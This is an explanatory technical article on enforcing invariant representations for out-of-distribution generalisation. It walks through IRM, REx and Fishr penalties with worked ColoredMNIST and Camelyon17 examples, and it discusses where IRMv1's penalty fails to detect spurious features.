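# Enforcing Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation: Penalties and Freezing

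## What is an invariant representation, and why try to enforce one?

In machine learning, an invariant representation is a set of features whose relation to the label stays the same in every setting the data come from. Researchers look for such representations because a model trained on data from a few hospitals, cameras or countries often loses accuracy in a new one. This problem is called distribution shift, meaning that the test data follow a different distribution from the training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) is a benchmark for studying it, with ten datasets from medicine, ecology, satellite imaging and other fields. Invariance methods aim mostly at domain generalisation, the case in which none of the test settings appear in training.

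In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. Translating new United Nations documents is an in-distribution test, while translating colloquial sentences from users is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Arjovsky adds that OOD generalisation has no solution without assumptions, since no method could handle test data unrelated to the training data. Researchers who study invariant representations assume that some relation between input and label holds in all the settings of interest, and that the training data come from settings different enough to identify it.

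Each such setting is an environment (often called a "domain" in the literature), such as one hospital, one camera or one image style. All environments have the same kind of input X and label Y, but the joint distribution of X and Y differs between them. Ordinary training pools the data across environments and minimises the average loss, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) pursue the harder goal of achieving a low loss in the worst environment of a large family that includes many unseen ones.

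A network trained to tell cows from camels in photographs can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, because most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, a method can use the difference to detect that the background is unstable, but only if it keeps the two countries' pictures separate. Shuffling all the examples together, which is standard practice, discards that information.

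### The definition

A neural network for classification has two parts. The representation, Φ, computes features from an input, and the head, w, usually a single linear layer, turns those features into a prediction, so the whole model is w(Φ(x)). Arjovsky and colleagues call Φ invariant across a set of environments if the same head minimises the loss in every one of them. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), which calls the two parts the "feature extractor" and "predictor", stresses that, unlike in ERM, the head must minimise the loss in each environment separately, not just the total loss.

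For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses, an equivalent condition is that the average label for each feature value is the same in every environment where that value occurs. This is because the head with the lowest expected loss in environment e outputs, for each feature value h, the average label among the inputs with that value, E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h]. One head can therefore be best in two environments only if these averages agree at every h that occurs in both. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also proves the converse, that if the averages agree on all shared values, they can be combined into a single head that is optimal in every environment. *A robust assessment for invariant representations* (2024) treats this equality as common ground among invariant learning methods, though some of them require the entire distribution of the label given the features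 to match. For a binary label the two requirements are equivalent, since the probability of one class determines the whole distribution.

A representation can meet the definition and still be useless. A Φ that maps every input to zero is invariant whenever the labels have the same average in all environments, but it predicts nothing, so a method must require a low loss as well as invariance. The condition also doesn't constrain feature values that occur in only one environment. If Φ records which hospital a slide came from, no two hospitals share a feature value, and a flexible enough head can store a separate rule for each. For inputs that do not overlap, Arjovsky and colleagues also assume that the head has a simple form, such as a linear one. Finally, invariance is relative to a list of environments, so average labels that agree in all the training environments may still differ in a new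 one.

Many methods in the older field of domain adaptation enforce a different kind of invariance, in which the distribution of the features Φ(X) is the same in every environment. Invariance of the label relation instead requires the average label for each feature value to be the same in every environment. Either kind can hold without the other. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers than another, the feature values can occur at different frequencies while the average label for each value stays the same. A feature can also occur equally often in every environment while its relation to the label reverses.

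An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the difference. Let X₁ be normally distributed with variance σ², let Y equal X₁ plus independent noise of the same variance, and let X₂ equal Y plus independent noise of variance 1, so that X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. There are two training environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A least-squares regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and gives X₁ only 0.09 and 0.05. ERM therefore relies almost entirely on the effect, and its error grows without limit as X₂ moves further from its usual values in a later environment. The regression on X₁ alone is preferable, but the variance of X₁ doubles between the two training environments, so a method that matched feature distributions could not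 leave X₁ unchanged.

Changes in how common each label is cause a similar problem for feature matching. Suppose half of the examples are positive in one environment and 90% are in another. Matched features force the classifier to answer "positive" equally often in both, so a classifier that is always right in the first must make errors in the second. Arjovsky and colleagues, who give this example, say its accuracy there is at most 20%. The limit is actually 60%, because the classifier can be right on all of the 50% of examples it labels positive and on the 10% that are truly negative. Their objection still holds, since the classifier gets at least 40% of the examples wrong.

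### ColoredMNIST and Camelyon17

Experiments on invariance penalties often use ColoredMNIST, an artificial dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 the provisional label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the provisional label 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25 to produce the final label. They coloured the image red for final label 1 and green for final label 0, then swapped the colour with a probability that depends on the environment, which is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 at test. A rule that predicts the label from shape alone is therefore right 75% of the time in every environment, while a rule that uses colour alone is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% at test.

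| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only (red means 1) | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape only (5 to 9 means 1) | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When colour and shape disagree, colour is more likely to be correct in both training environments. The most accurate rule on the pooled training data therefore follows colour every time, even if the learner can also use shape. This rule has 10% accuracy at test.

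The definition of invariance rules out colour but not digit shape. Among red images, the share with label 1 is about 0.8 in the first environment, 0.9 in the second and 0.1 at test, so the best head on a colour feature differs even between the two training environments. But only its probabilities differ. The best decision rule in both is "red means 1", so a criterion that compared only decisions would not rule out colour. Matching feature distributions would not rule it out either, because about half of the images are red in every environment. Matching the features separately within each class would, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge, but only because the mix of digits and the mix of labels happen to be identical in all three environments.

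ColoredMNIST is deliberately difficult because colour, the spurious cue, predicts the label better than shape, the invariant one, throughout training. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, warn that some methods can do well on it just by picking the second-easiest feature to learn, which here happens to be shape. They therefore also use a reversed version in which shape is the stronger predictor, and those methods fail on it.

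Camelyon17 is the realistic counterpart to ColoredMNIST. The WILDS version contains 455,954 image patches of 96 by 96 pixels, cut from slides of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients at five hospitals. The task is to decide whether the central 32-by-32 region of a patch shows tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the 302,436 training patches come from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals, and the 85,054 test patches come from ten slides at a different hospital. The remaining hospital provides the validation data. Tumour and normal patches are equally common, so guessing scores 50%. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that points to differences in staining as the main source of variation between hospitals, and *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) also mentions differences between scanners. Accuracy can drop a lot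 at new hospitals. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), an ERM network scored 97% on held-out patches from the training hospitals but 79% and 67% at the other two. Nobody planted a spurious feature in these slides, so nobody knows which features are invariant or how accurate the best invariant rule would be, whereas both are known in advance for ColoredMNIST.

### From causal prediction to deep networks

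The idea of learning from invariance comes from the study of cause and effect. Economists and statisticians had long observed, under names such as "autonomy" and "modularity", that a causal mechanism keeps working when something else in the system changes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this observation into a procedure for finding causes, called invariant causal prediction. If the environments differ through interventions on any variables except Y, the distribution of Y given all of its direct causes is the same in every environment. The procedure uses this fact to search for the causes. It regresses Y on each subset of the measured variables, tests whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment, and discards the subsets that fail. The variables that appear in every remaining subset are causes of Y, with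 a controlled probability of error.

One of their examples comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the data with interventions than in the data without, so the empty subset fails the test. When the regression includes the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the two sets of data no longer differ significantly, so that subset passes. The method doesn't require knowing what the interventions were, but the environments must differ. If they are all alike, too many subsets pass and the procedure identifies no cause.

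This procedure suits a table of gene activities much better than an image. The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, and a colour patch from Camelyon17 consists of 27,648 numbers. A more fundamental problem, Arjovsky and colleagues argue, is that causal relations hold between the things an image depicts, not between its pixels. Their invariant risk minimisation (IRM) still compares environments, but instead of choosing among given variables, it learns a function Φ that computes new ones from the raw input. IRM also sets a weaker condition, requiring only that the expected label given Φ's output be the same in every environment. Invariant causal prediction requires the errors to have the same distribution everywhere, so it would reject even X₁ in the three-variable case above, where the noise in Y changes from one environment to the next.

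The hope that invariance leads to OOD accuracy rests on a result in the same work. Suppose all environments arise from one causal model through interventions that don't change the expected value of Y given its direct causes. Then three conditions on a predictor are equivalent: it is invariant across all the environments, it uses only those direct causes, and it has the lowest possible worst-case loss. However, the result concerns invariance across all the environments, and training data cover only a handful. According to Bottou's web page for the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, last updated in April 2022, making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem".

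### Penalising and freezing

Taken literally, the definition makes training a nested problem, since checking any candidate Φ means finding the best head for it in each environment. Practical methods take one of two approaches. A penalty method adds a term to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ, that grows as some measurable quantity, such as a gradient or a loss, departs from what invariance would require. IRM, REx and Fishr work this way. All the network's weights keep changing, and every step involves a trade-off between the penalty and the ordinary loss. A freezing method obtains a representation by some other means, stops updating its weights, and trains only the head. Zhang and colleagues use both approaches, applying the same penalties to fully trainable networks and to heads on top of a frozen representation.

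Freezing Φ keeps it unchanged but does not make it invariant. If a frozen network has learned only colour, the share of label 1 among red images is still 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 in the three environments, and no head can recover the digit's shape from its features. If the frozen features record shape and colour separately, the representation as a whole still fails the definition, because the expected label given both cues changes with the environment. A head can make invariant predictions from these features by giving colour no weight, but one fitted by ERM to the pooled training data will use colour, because it is the stronger cue there.

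## How do IRM, REx and Fishr turn invariance into a penalty?

IRM, REx and Fishr all minimise a loss of the same form. Write Rᵉ for the risk in environment e, which is the model's average loss on data from that environment. Training then minimises

(average of Rᵉ over the training environments) + λ × (penalty).

With λ = 0 this is ordinary training with equal weight on each environment, and with a very large λ the penalty dominates. The methods differ in what they compute in each environment. IRM checks whether the head is optimal there, REx compares the risks, and Fishr compares how much the gradient varies between examples. The definition of invariance uses a different quantity, the average label for each feature value, but estimating it for the features of a deep network would take far too much data.

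### IRM: from a two-level problem to one derivative

Arjovsky and colleagues start from the definition and write it as a constraint:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: for every training environment e, no head w̄ gives a lower Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) than w does.

Here w∘Φ is the whole model, w(Φ(x)), and w̄ is any competing head. This is the nested, or two-level, problem mentioned earlier. Every update of Φ changes which heads are best, so training would require refitting a head in each environment at every step, which is impractical for a network that needs thousands of updates.

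The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty for how far w is from optimal in each environment. The obvious measure, the squared distance between w and the environment's own best head, is a poor penalty, even though the best head has an exact formula for linear heads and squared error. Take the earlier example in which X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ an effect, and let Φ output the pair (X₁, c·X₂), where c scales the effect. The head w = (1, 0) uses only the cause. In the environment with σ² = 10, the best head puts a weight of 0.91/c on the second feature, so the squared distance is 0.83 × (1 + 1/c²) for any c other than zero. That is about 83 at c = 0.1, 1.7 at c = 1 and 0.83 at c = 10. The penalty shrinks as c grows and drops to zero only when c is exactly zero, so gradient descent would move c away from zero, which is the right answer.

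Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by measuring how badly w violates the equations that define the best head:

‖E[ΦᵀΦ]w − E[ΦᵀY]‖².

When the loss is half the squared error, this is the squared length of the gradient of the risk with respect to w. In the example, it equals 100c² in the first environment and 400c² in the second. Both are smooth in c and reach their minimum at c = 0.

There is still a loophole. If the network multiplies its features by a small number γ and divides the head by γ, its predictions stay the same while the penalty shrinks by a factor of γ². To close it, Arjovsky and colleagues fix the head. This costs nothing in principle, because Φ can absorb any invertible transformation of the features, so they can choose any non-zero head in advance and search only for representations that make it optimal. For linear models they prove that a single number is enough, and they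 set it to 1.0. The result is

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient ∇ taken with respect to w at w = 1.0.

Φ is now the whole network, including its output layer, and w is a fixed dummy multiplier applied to every output. The gradient is a single number, the rate at which the risk in environment e changes as w increases. For a binary classifier trained with cross-entropy, it is the average of (p − y)·z, where z is the network's raw output, p the probability computed from it and y the label, 0 or 1.

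A penalty of zero means that, to first order, rescaling the outputs would not lower the risk in any training environment. IRMv1 thus makes the best output scale equal across environments by requiring it to be 1 in each. This single condition per environment is far less than the definition requires, and a network can satisfy it without being invariant. As before, only the ordinary loss rules out a network that always outputs zero. The objective is also non-convex, so the solution can depend on the initial weights.

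At each training step, the program draws examples from every environment and splits each environment's examples into two halves. It computes the derivative of the loss with respect to w on each half and multiplies the two results. The product of two independent estimates is correct on average, whereas squaring a single noisy estimate would add the variance of the noise to the penalty. The program then adds the weighted penalty to the loss and updates the network. This update needs second derivatives because the penalty contains first derivatives. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code multiplies the ordinary error by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unweighted, which amounts to λ = 100,000.

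ColoredMNIST shows why λ must be large. The label Y is +1 or −1, and so is the feature F, which is either the colour or the digit's shape class. The network predicts a·F, and the loss is half the squared error. If r is the average of Y·F in an environment, the risk there is ½(1 − 2ar + a²) and its derivative with respect to w is a(a − r). Colour is 80% accurate in one environment and 90% in the other, so r is 0.6 and 0.8. Shape is 75% accurate in both, so r is 0.5 in each. For each rule, the table uses the value of a that minimises the ordinary loss.

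| Rule | a | Average risk | Derivative in environments 1 and 2 | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.7 | 0.255 | +0.07 and −0.07 | 0.0049 |
| Shape | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The colour rule is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. Its total loss is 0.255 + 0.0049λ, against 0.375 for the shape rule, so the shape rule has the lower loss once λ exceeds 0.12/0.0049, or about 25. The calculation compares only these two rules, but a network can also combine the two cues, so training with λ = 25 might not produce the shape rule.

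### REx: equal risks

On ColoredMNIST, a model that relies on colour has a different risk in each training environment, while one that relies on shape has the same risk in both. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose using this difference directly as a penalty. Their method, risk extrapolation (REx), has two versions. The simpler one, V-REx, penalises the variance of the risks:

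minimise Σₑ Rᵉ + λ · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ),

where m is the number of training environments. At each step the program computes the average loss in every environment, takes the variance of those m numbers, and updates the weights. It needs no dummy head and no second derivatives. V-REx makes only the risks equal, a weaker condition than the matching error distributions of invariant causal prediction.

Suppose for simplicity that the risks are error rates. On ColoredMNIST, the colour rule has error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule has an error rate of 0.25 in both environments, so its variance is 0. If the loss uses the mean risk, it is 0.15 + 0.0025λ for the colour rule and 0.25 for the shape rule, so the shape rule has the lower loss only if λ exceeds 40. If the loss uses the sum of the risks, as in the formula above, the threshold doubles to 80,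 so a penalty weight is hard to interpret without the exact form of the loss.

This example, too, compares only two rules, and a mixture of them can have a lower loss than either. Suppose a model follows colour on a random fraction k of the images and shape on the rest. Its mean error is 0.25 − 0.1k and its variance is 0.0025k², so for λ above 20 the best fraction is k = 20/λ. At λ = 40, the best mixture follows colour on half of the images, with a total loss of 0.225 against 0.25 for either pure rule. At λ = 10,000 the best fraction falls to 0.2%, but it never reaches zero for finite λ.

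When the first term of the V-REx loss is the mean risk R̄, each environment contributes its ordinary gradient multiplied by 1 + 2λ(Rᵉ − R̄). For the colour rule at λ = 40, this factor is 5 in the first environment and −3 in the second, so the update pushes the loss up in the second, easier environment. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that this is counter-intuitive, but argue that good OOD accuracy can require it.

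The other version, minimax REx, explains the word "extrapolation". It minimises the largest weighted sum of the risks, Σₑ μₑRᵉ, over all weights μₑ that add up to 1 and are no smaller than a chosen floor μ. This maximum has a simple form:

(1 − mμ) · maxₑ Rᵉ + μ · Σₑ Rᵉ.

With μ = 0, the objective is the risk in the worst training environment, as in group distributionally robust optimisation. A negative floor on the weights lets them describe environments more extreme than any in the training data. On ColoredMNIST, a weight of 8 on the first environment and −7 on the second gives a colour-swap probability of 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9, which matches the test environment. Any μ below −0.5 is enough to favour shape over colour, because the colour rule's worst-case risk then exceeds the shape rule's 0.25. With μ below −8, the weights can describe an impossible environment, with a swap probability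 above 1. Krueger and colleagues recognise that extrapolation can produce negative probabilities.

With two environments, minimax REx in effect penalises the absolute difference between the risks, while V-REx penalises the squared difference. As μ falls or λ grows without limit, both versions force the risks to be equal. Krueger and colleagues recommend V-REx in practice because they found it simpler, more stable and more effective.

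#### Covariate shift

Krueger and colleagues argue that REx can also help under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays fixed. The raw input is then already an invariant representation, so the IRM constraint does not rule out anything ERM would learn. But the risks can still differ between training environments, and REx penalises that difference.

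In their example, a model cannot distinguish between two kinds of input, A and B, and must guess. Mistaking an A for a B incurs a loss of 2, and mistaking a B for an A incurs a loss of 4. Suppose that 10% of the inputs are B in one training environment and 20% in the other. ERM always answers A, for an average loss of 0.6, but its loss rises to 4 if every input in a later environment is B. The risks in the two training environments are equal only if the model answers B two-thirds of the time. Its loss is then 1.33 whatever the mix of inputs, which is the lowest achievable worst-case loss but more than twice ERM's average training loss.

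To test the argument, Krueger and colleagues made three versions of ColoredMNIST in which the training environments also differ in how often particular classes, digits or shades of colour occur. The version with unequal classes also changes the label frequencies, so it isn't pure covariate shift. V-REx had higher test accuracy than IRM in all three. They then tried 340 random hyperparameter settings at each level of imbalance. At some of the strongest imbalances, IRM never beat chance, and REx did so in only 4.4% of runs for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades.

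Equal risks are the wrong target when some environments are inherently noisier than others. In the three-variable example, predicting Y from X₁ gives a mean squared error of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, because the noise in Y differs. Predicting Y from its effect X₂ gives an error of 1 in both. The V-REx objective is therefore lower for the spurious X₂ rule at every λ, since that rule has lower risk and its risk does not vary between environments. The IRMv1 penalty is zero for the X₁ rule and positive for the X₂ rule, so a large enough λ makes the IRMv1 objective lower for the X₁ rule.

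Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness when they repeated the linear simulations of Arjovsky and colleagues. In one setting where the noise in the label varied, the mean squared error in the weights on the effects was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM. They assume in their theoretical results that this noise is constant. They then prove that, given three distinct interventions on every input variable of a linear model, a regression with equal risks must recover the causal coefficients.

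### Fishr: equal gradient variances

A risk reduces an environment to one number. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, compare environments in more detail by using the gradients of individual examples. The gradient of an example's loss gives, for each weight of the network, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Let gₑⁱ be the gradient for example i in environment e, ḡₑ the average of these gradients, and nₑ the number of examples. The gradient variance of the environment is

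vₑ = Σᵢ (gₑⁱ − ḡₑ)² / (nₑ − 1),

where the square applies to each component separately, so vₑ has one entry per weight. With v̄ as the average of vₑ over the m environments, the loss is

(1/m) Σₑ Rᵉ + λ · (1/m) Σₑ ‖vₑ − v̄‖².

The penalty is zero when the gradients for each included weight have the same variance in every training environment, even if their means differ.

Fishr can use the gradients of all the network's weights, only the feature extractor's, or only the head's. Ramé and colleagues tried all three on ColoredMNIST. On larger image datasets they used only the head's, because storing a separate gradient for every example over all the weights of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, took too much memory. Penalising only the head's gradients still changes the representation, because those gradients depend on the features the head receives.

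At each training step, this less compute-intensive version computes the ordinary loss in each environment, then the head's gradient for every example, then the variances of those gradients. It averages each variance with those from earlier steps, because a small batch gives a noisy estimate. After an initial phase without the penalty, it adds the weighted penalty to the loss before updating the whole network. Ramé and colleagues found that training took 2.7% longer on a dataset with 7 classes and 6.5% longer on one with 345.

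#### The relation to V-REx

For a binary classifier that predicts probability p for label y, the gradient with respect to the head's bias is p − y. If these gradients average zero, their variance is the mean squared error. Matching the variances for the bias therefore means matching the risks, as V-REx does, but with squared error in place of cross-entropy. The gradient for the weight on feature k, whose value is zₖ, is (p − y)·zₖ, so the corresponding term compares squared errors weighted by zₖ². If the features are 0 or 1, this amounts to comparing the error among the examples that have each feature. This is why Ramé and colleagues call Fishr a "feature-adaptive version of V-REx".

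On ColoredMNIST, a colour rule that gives its preferred label a probability of 0.85 has a bias-gradient variance of 0.1625 in the first environment and 0.0925 in the second. A shape rule that gives its preferred label a probability of 0.75 has a variance of 0.1875 in both. The bias-gradient variance alone therefore distinguishes the two rules, as the risks do.

#### The relation to the Hessian

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the risk with respect to the weights, describes how sharply the risk curves around the current weights. If two environments have the same risk at those weights but different curvature, a small change in the weights might barely change the risk in one and raise it steeply in the other. Ramé and colleagues treat this as a sign that the network solves the task differently in the two environments. Under simplifying assumptions, the inconsistency score they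 use is the gap between the risks plus a term that grows with the largest ratio between the curvatures.

Computing Hessians during training is expensive, so Fishr uses gradient variances as a stand-in. The justification has three steps:

1. The Hessian is close to the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of gradients over labels drawn from the model's own predictions.
2. That matrix resembles its "empirical" version, which uses the real labels.
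3. When the average gradient is zero, the empirical version equals the covariance matrix of the gradients, up to a constant factor. The diagonal of the covariance matrix is the gradient variance.

The second step is the weakest because it holds only under strong assumptions, including that the model's predictions converge to the true distribution of the labels. Ramé and colleagues concede that this step gives up theoretical guarantees for efficiency. Their measurements on ColoredMNIST support the approximation. In a network trained by ERM, the cosine similarity between the gradient variance and the diagonal of the Hessian was above 0.99 in both environments, though this measures only direction, not size. Fishr reduced the squared distance between the two environments' Hessian diagonals to 0.00027, from 0.29 under ERM, and the squared gap between their risks to 0.0000038, from 0.01.

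Other methods use related penalties. IGA, by Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), penalises the squared distance between the environments' average gradients. Fish, by Shi and colleagues (2021), rewards a large dot product between those gradients, so that an update that lowers the loss in one environment also lowers it in the others. CLOvE, by Wald and colleagues (2021), penalises miscalibration, the gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right, in each environment.

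### Penalty annealing

None of these methods worked well on ColoredMNIST with a large penalty from the start. In their released code for IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues use penalty annealing, which keeps λ small for a number of epochs (passes through the training data) and then raises it sharply. The initial phase is close to ERM pretraining. Ramé and colleagues list the settings, which came from a random search over 50 trials. Training lasts 501 epochs, and λ jumps to about 91,257 at epoch 190. Krueger and colleagues lower the learning rate in proportion when λ rises, which stops the much larger loss from producing huge updates.

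Krueger and colleagues explain why the timing of the jump matters. If it comes too early, before the network has learned any predictive features, the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to give every input the same output, which stops further learning. If it comes too late, the network has begun to memorise the training examples, including those with randomly flipped labels. Its losses then approach zero in every environment, so the differences between them shrink towards zero too. In a very long run of plain ERM, both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties fell almost to zero even though neither was part of the loss.

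The best time to raise λ is therefore after the network has learned predictive features but before it memorises. Krueger and colleagues propose raising it when accuracy on the training examples starts to exceed accuracy on held-out examples with the same average colour correlation, which requires no test data. However, they based this rule on ColoredMNIST runs and say it needs testing on another task. They also found that the length of pretraining was critical to the result. For Fishr's experiments on larger datasets, Ramé and colleagues made the step at which the penalty starts a hyperparameter, drawn at random from anywhere in a run of 5,000 steps.

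### The original results on ColoredMNIST

The table gives the accuracies first reported for each method. Krueger and colleagues kept the hyperparameters of Arjovsky and colleagues and replaced only the penalty, as Ramé and colleagues did later.

| Source | Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| | IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
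| | ERM on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Krueger and colleagues | Worst training environment (μ = 0) | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| | Minimax REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| | V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Ramé and colleagues | ERM | 86.4 | 14.0 |
| | IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 |
| | V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 |
| | Fishr, head only | 71.0 | 69.5 |
| | Fishr, all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| | Fishr, feature extractor only | 65.6 | 73.8 |

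All the penalties improved greatly on ERM and came within about ten points of the 75% that the best shape-only rule can reach. Minimising the worst training risk helped very little, because the colour rule beats the shape rule even in the harder of the two training environments. The differences among the penalties are small compared with their gain over ERM, and the standard deviations over repeated runs were mostly between one and two points. The comparison is weaker evidence about unseen environments because Krueger and colleagues mark some of the results in their table as tuned on the test set.

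Fishr applied to the feature extractor has the highest test accuracy in the table, but this is not a sign of invariance, because it scored eight points higher at test than in training. A rule that used only shape would be equally accurate in both. Krueger and colleagues note that higher accuracy at test than in training usually means the network has learned something like "the opposite of the colour", which is correct 90% of the time in the test environment. Ramé and colleagues also tested the networks on grey digits, where colour gives no information, and this version of Fishr scored 70.0%.

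On the same grey digits, the ERM network, trained without a penalty, scored 71.0%, higher than IRM (66.1%), V-REx (68.6%) and every version of Fishr. It had therefore learned to recognise shape about as well as the penalised networks, even though its predictions on coloured digits followed colour.

Ramé and colleagues also ran the methods on a version of ColoredMNIST without the random label flips, where shape predicts the label perfectly. ERM, which has no penalty, reached 91.8% test accuracy. V-REx reached 95.3%, as did Fishr on the head, but IRM reached only 82.2%. The IRM penalty lowered accuracy by almost ten points with the same settings that had raised it by about fifty on the original dataset.

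## Does a small penalty mean the representation is invariant?

A predictor that is optimal in every environment has an IRMv1 penalty of zero, but the converse is false. A network can have a zero or nearly zero penalty and still rely on a spurious feature, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

### What the scalar head misses

The definition of invariance compares the chosen head with every other function of the features, but IRMv1 compares it only with rescaled copies of itself. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows how this narrower comparison can fail in a problem with two binary inputs, X₁ and X₂. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ is a copy of Y whose sign flips with probability α in every environment. X₂ is a copy of Y whose sign flips with a probability β that differs between environments. X₁ corresponds to digit shape in ColoredMNIST,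 and X₂ to colour.

Consider predictors of the form f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, with half the squared error as the loss. Let r = 1 − 2α be the average of Y·X₁ and s = 1 − 2β the average of Y·X₂. The derivative that IRMv1 penalises is then

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂rs − w₁r − w₂s.

This can be zero in two environments with different values of s only if the terms containing s cancel, which requires w₂(2w₁r − 1) = 0. One solution is w₂ = 0, which gives either the invariant predictor w₁ = r or the useless predictor w₁ = 0. The other is w₁ = 1/(2r), and the remaining terms then give w₂² = ½ − 1/(4r²). With α = 0.1, this gives w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ = 0.331. The second solution depends on the spurious input, but its penalty is exactly zero for every value of β, so adding more training environments doesn't rule it out.

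The table compares the predictors when β is 0.2 and 0.25 in the training environments and 0.9 at test.

| Predictor | w₁ | w₂ | Average training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.800 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Non-invariant, zero IRMv1 penalty | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.159 | 0.382 |
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.156 | 0.304 |

When λ is very large, only predictors with a penalty near zero can minimise the objective. Among these, the non-invariant predictor has the lowest training loss. It gives more weight to X₂ and has a higher test loss than the ERM predictor.

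The penalty does not detect the problem because two errors cancel. In the environment with β = 0.2, the non-invariant predictor outputs 0.956 when both inputs are +1, although the average label there is 0.946. When X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1, it outputs 0.294, although the average label is 0.385. The predictor is slightly overconfident when the inputs agree and underconfident when they disagree, so rescaling all its outputs would not help. Under the full definition, the average label for each output value must be the same in every training environment. For the output 0.294, it is 0.385 in this environment and 0.5 in the other, so the predictor does not meet the definition.

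This solution exists only if r² is greater than ½, which means α is below about 0.146. In the original ColoredMNIST, the dataset on which IRM first succeeded, α is 0.25, so the solution does not exist there, at least for squared error.

#### A criterion that compares environments directly

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure to how indirectly IRM relates environments. Full IRM requires the average label at each output f to equal g(f), where g is the same function in every environment (for squared error, g(f) = f). The average labels therefore agree across environments as a by-product. IRMv1 keeps only an average of this condition over all outputs, E[fY] = E[f·g(f)]. The right-hand side depends on how often each output occurs, which varies between environments, so the condition no longer forces anything to be equal across them.

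Huh and Baidya's alternative, MRI, requires the average output for each label value to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that E[fY] be the same. In the two-input problem, E[fY] is w₁r + w₂s, which is equal across environments only if w₂ = 0. This condition is linear in the weights, so a linear predictor has a single optimum. They prove that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features from a linear predictor if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions and the environments are sufficiently varied. Unlike earlier guarantees for IRM, theirs doesn't assume normally distributed noise.

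The experiments in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* include ColoredMNIST and a variant of it. In the variant, shape predicts the label 90% of the time, while colour predicts it 100% and 80% of the time in training and 10% at test. A third task, Shape-Texture, uses images of two overlaid waves. The orientation of the coarse wave is the invariant feature, and that of the fine wave is the spurious one. The table gives the average training and test loss, with an oracle as the invariant reference.

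| Task | ERM | IRMv1 | MRI-v1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-Texture regression | 0.16 / 1.37 | 0.23 / 0.62 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.46 / 0.46 |
| Original ColoredMNIST | 0.36 / 1.44 | 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.58 |
| ColoredMNIST variant | 0.13 / 0.73 | 0.17 / 0.47 | 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.22 / 0.24 |

On Shape-Texture and the ColoredMNIST variant, IRMv1 has a lower training loss than the oracle but a much higher test loss. This is what one would expect from a non-invariant solution with a penalty near zero. These results come from an augmented Lagrangian solver, which enforces the constraint without a very large λ. With an ordinary penalty, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 on both versions of ColoredMNIST, which is the loss of a network that gives each label a probability of one half.

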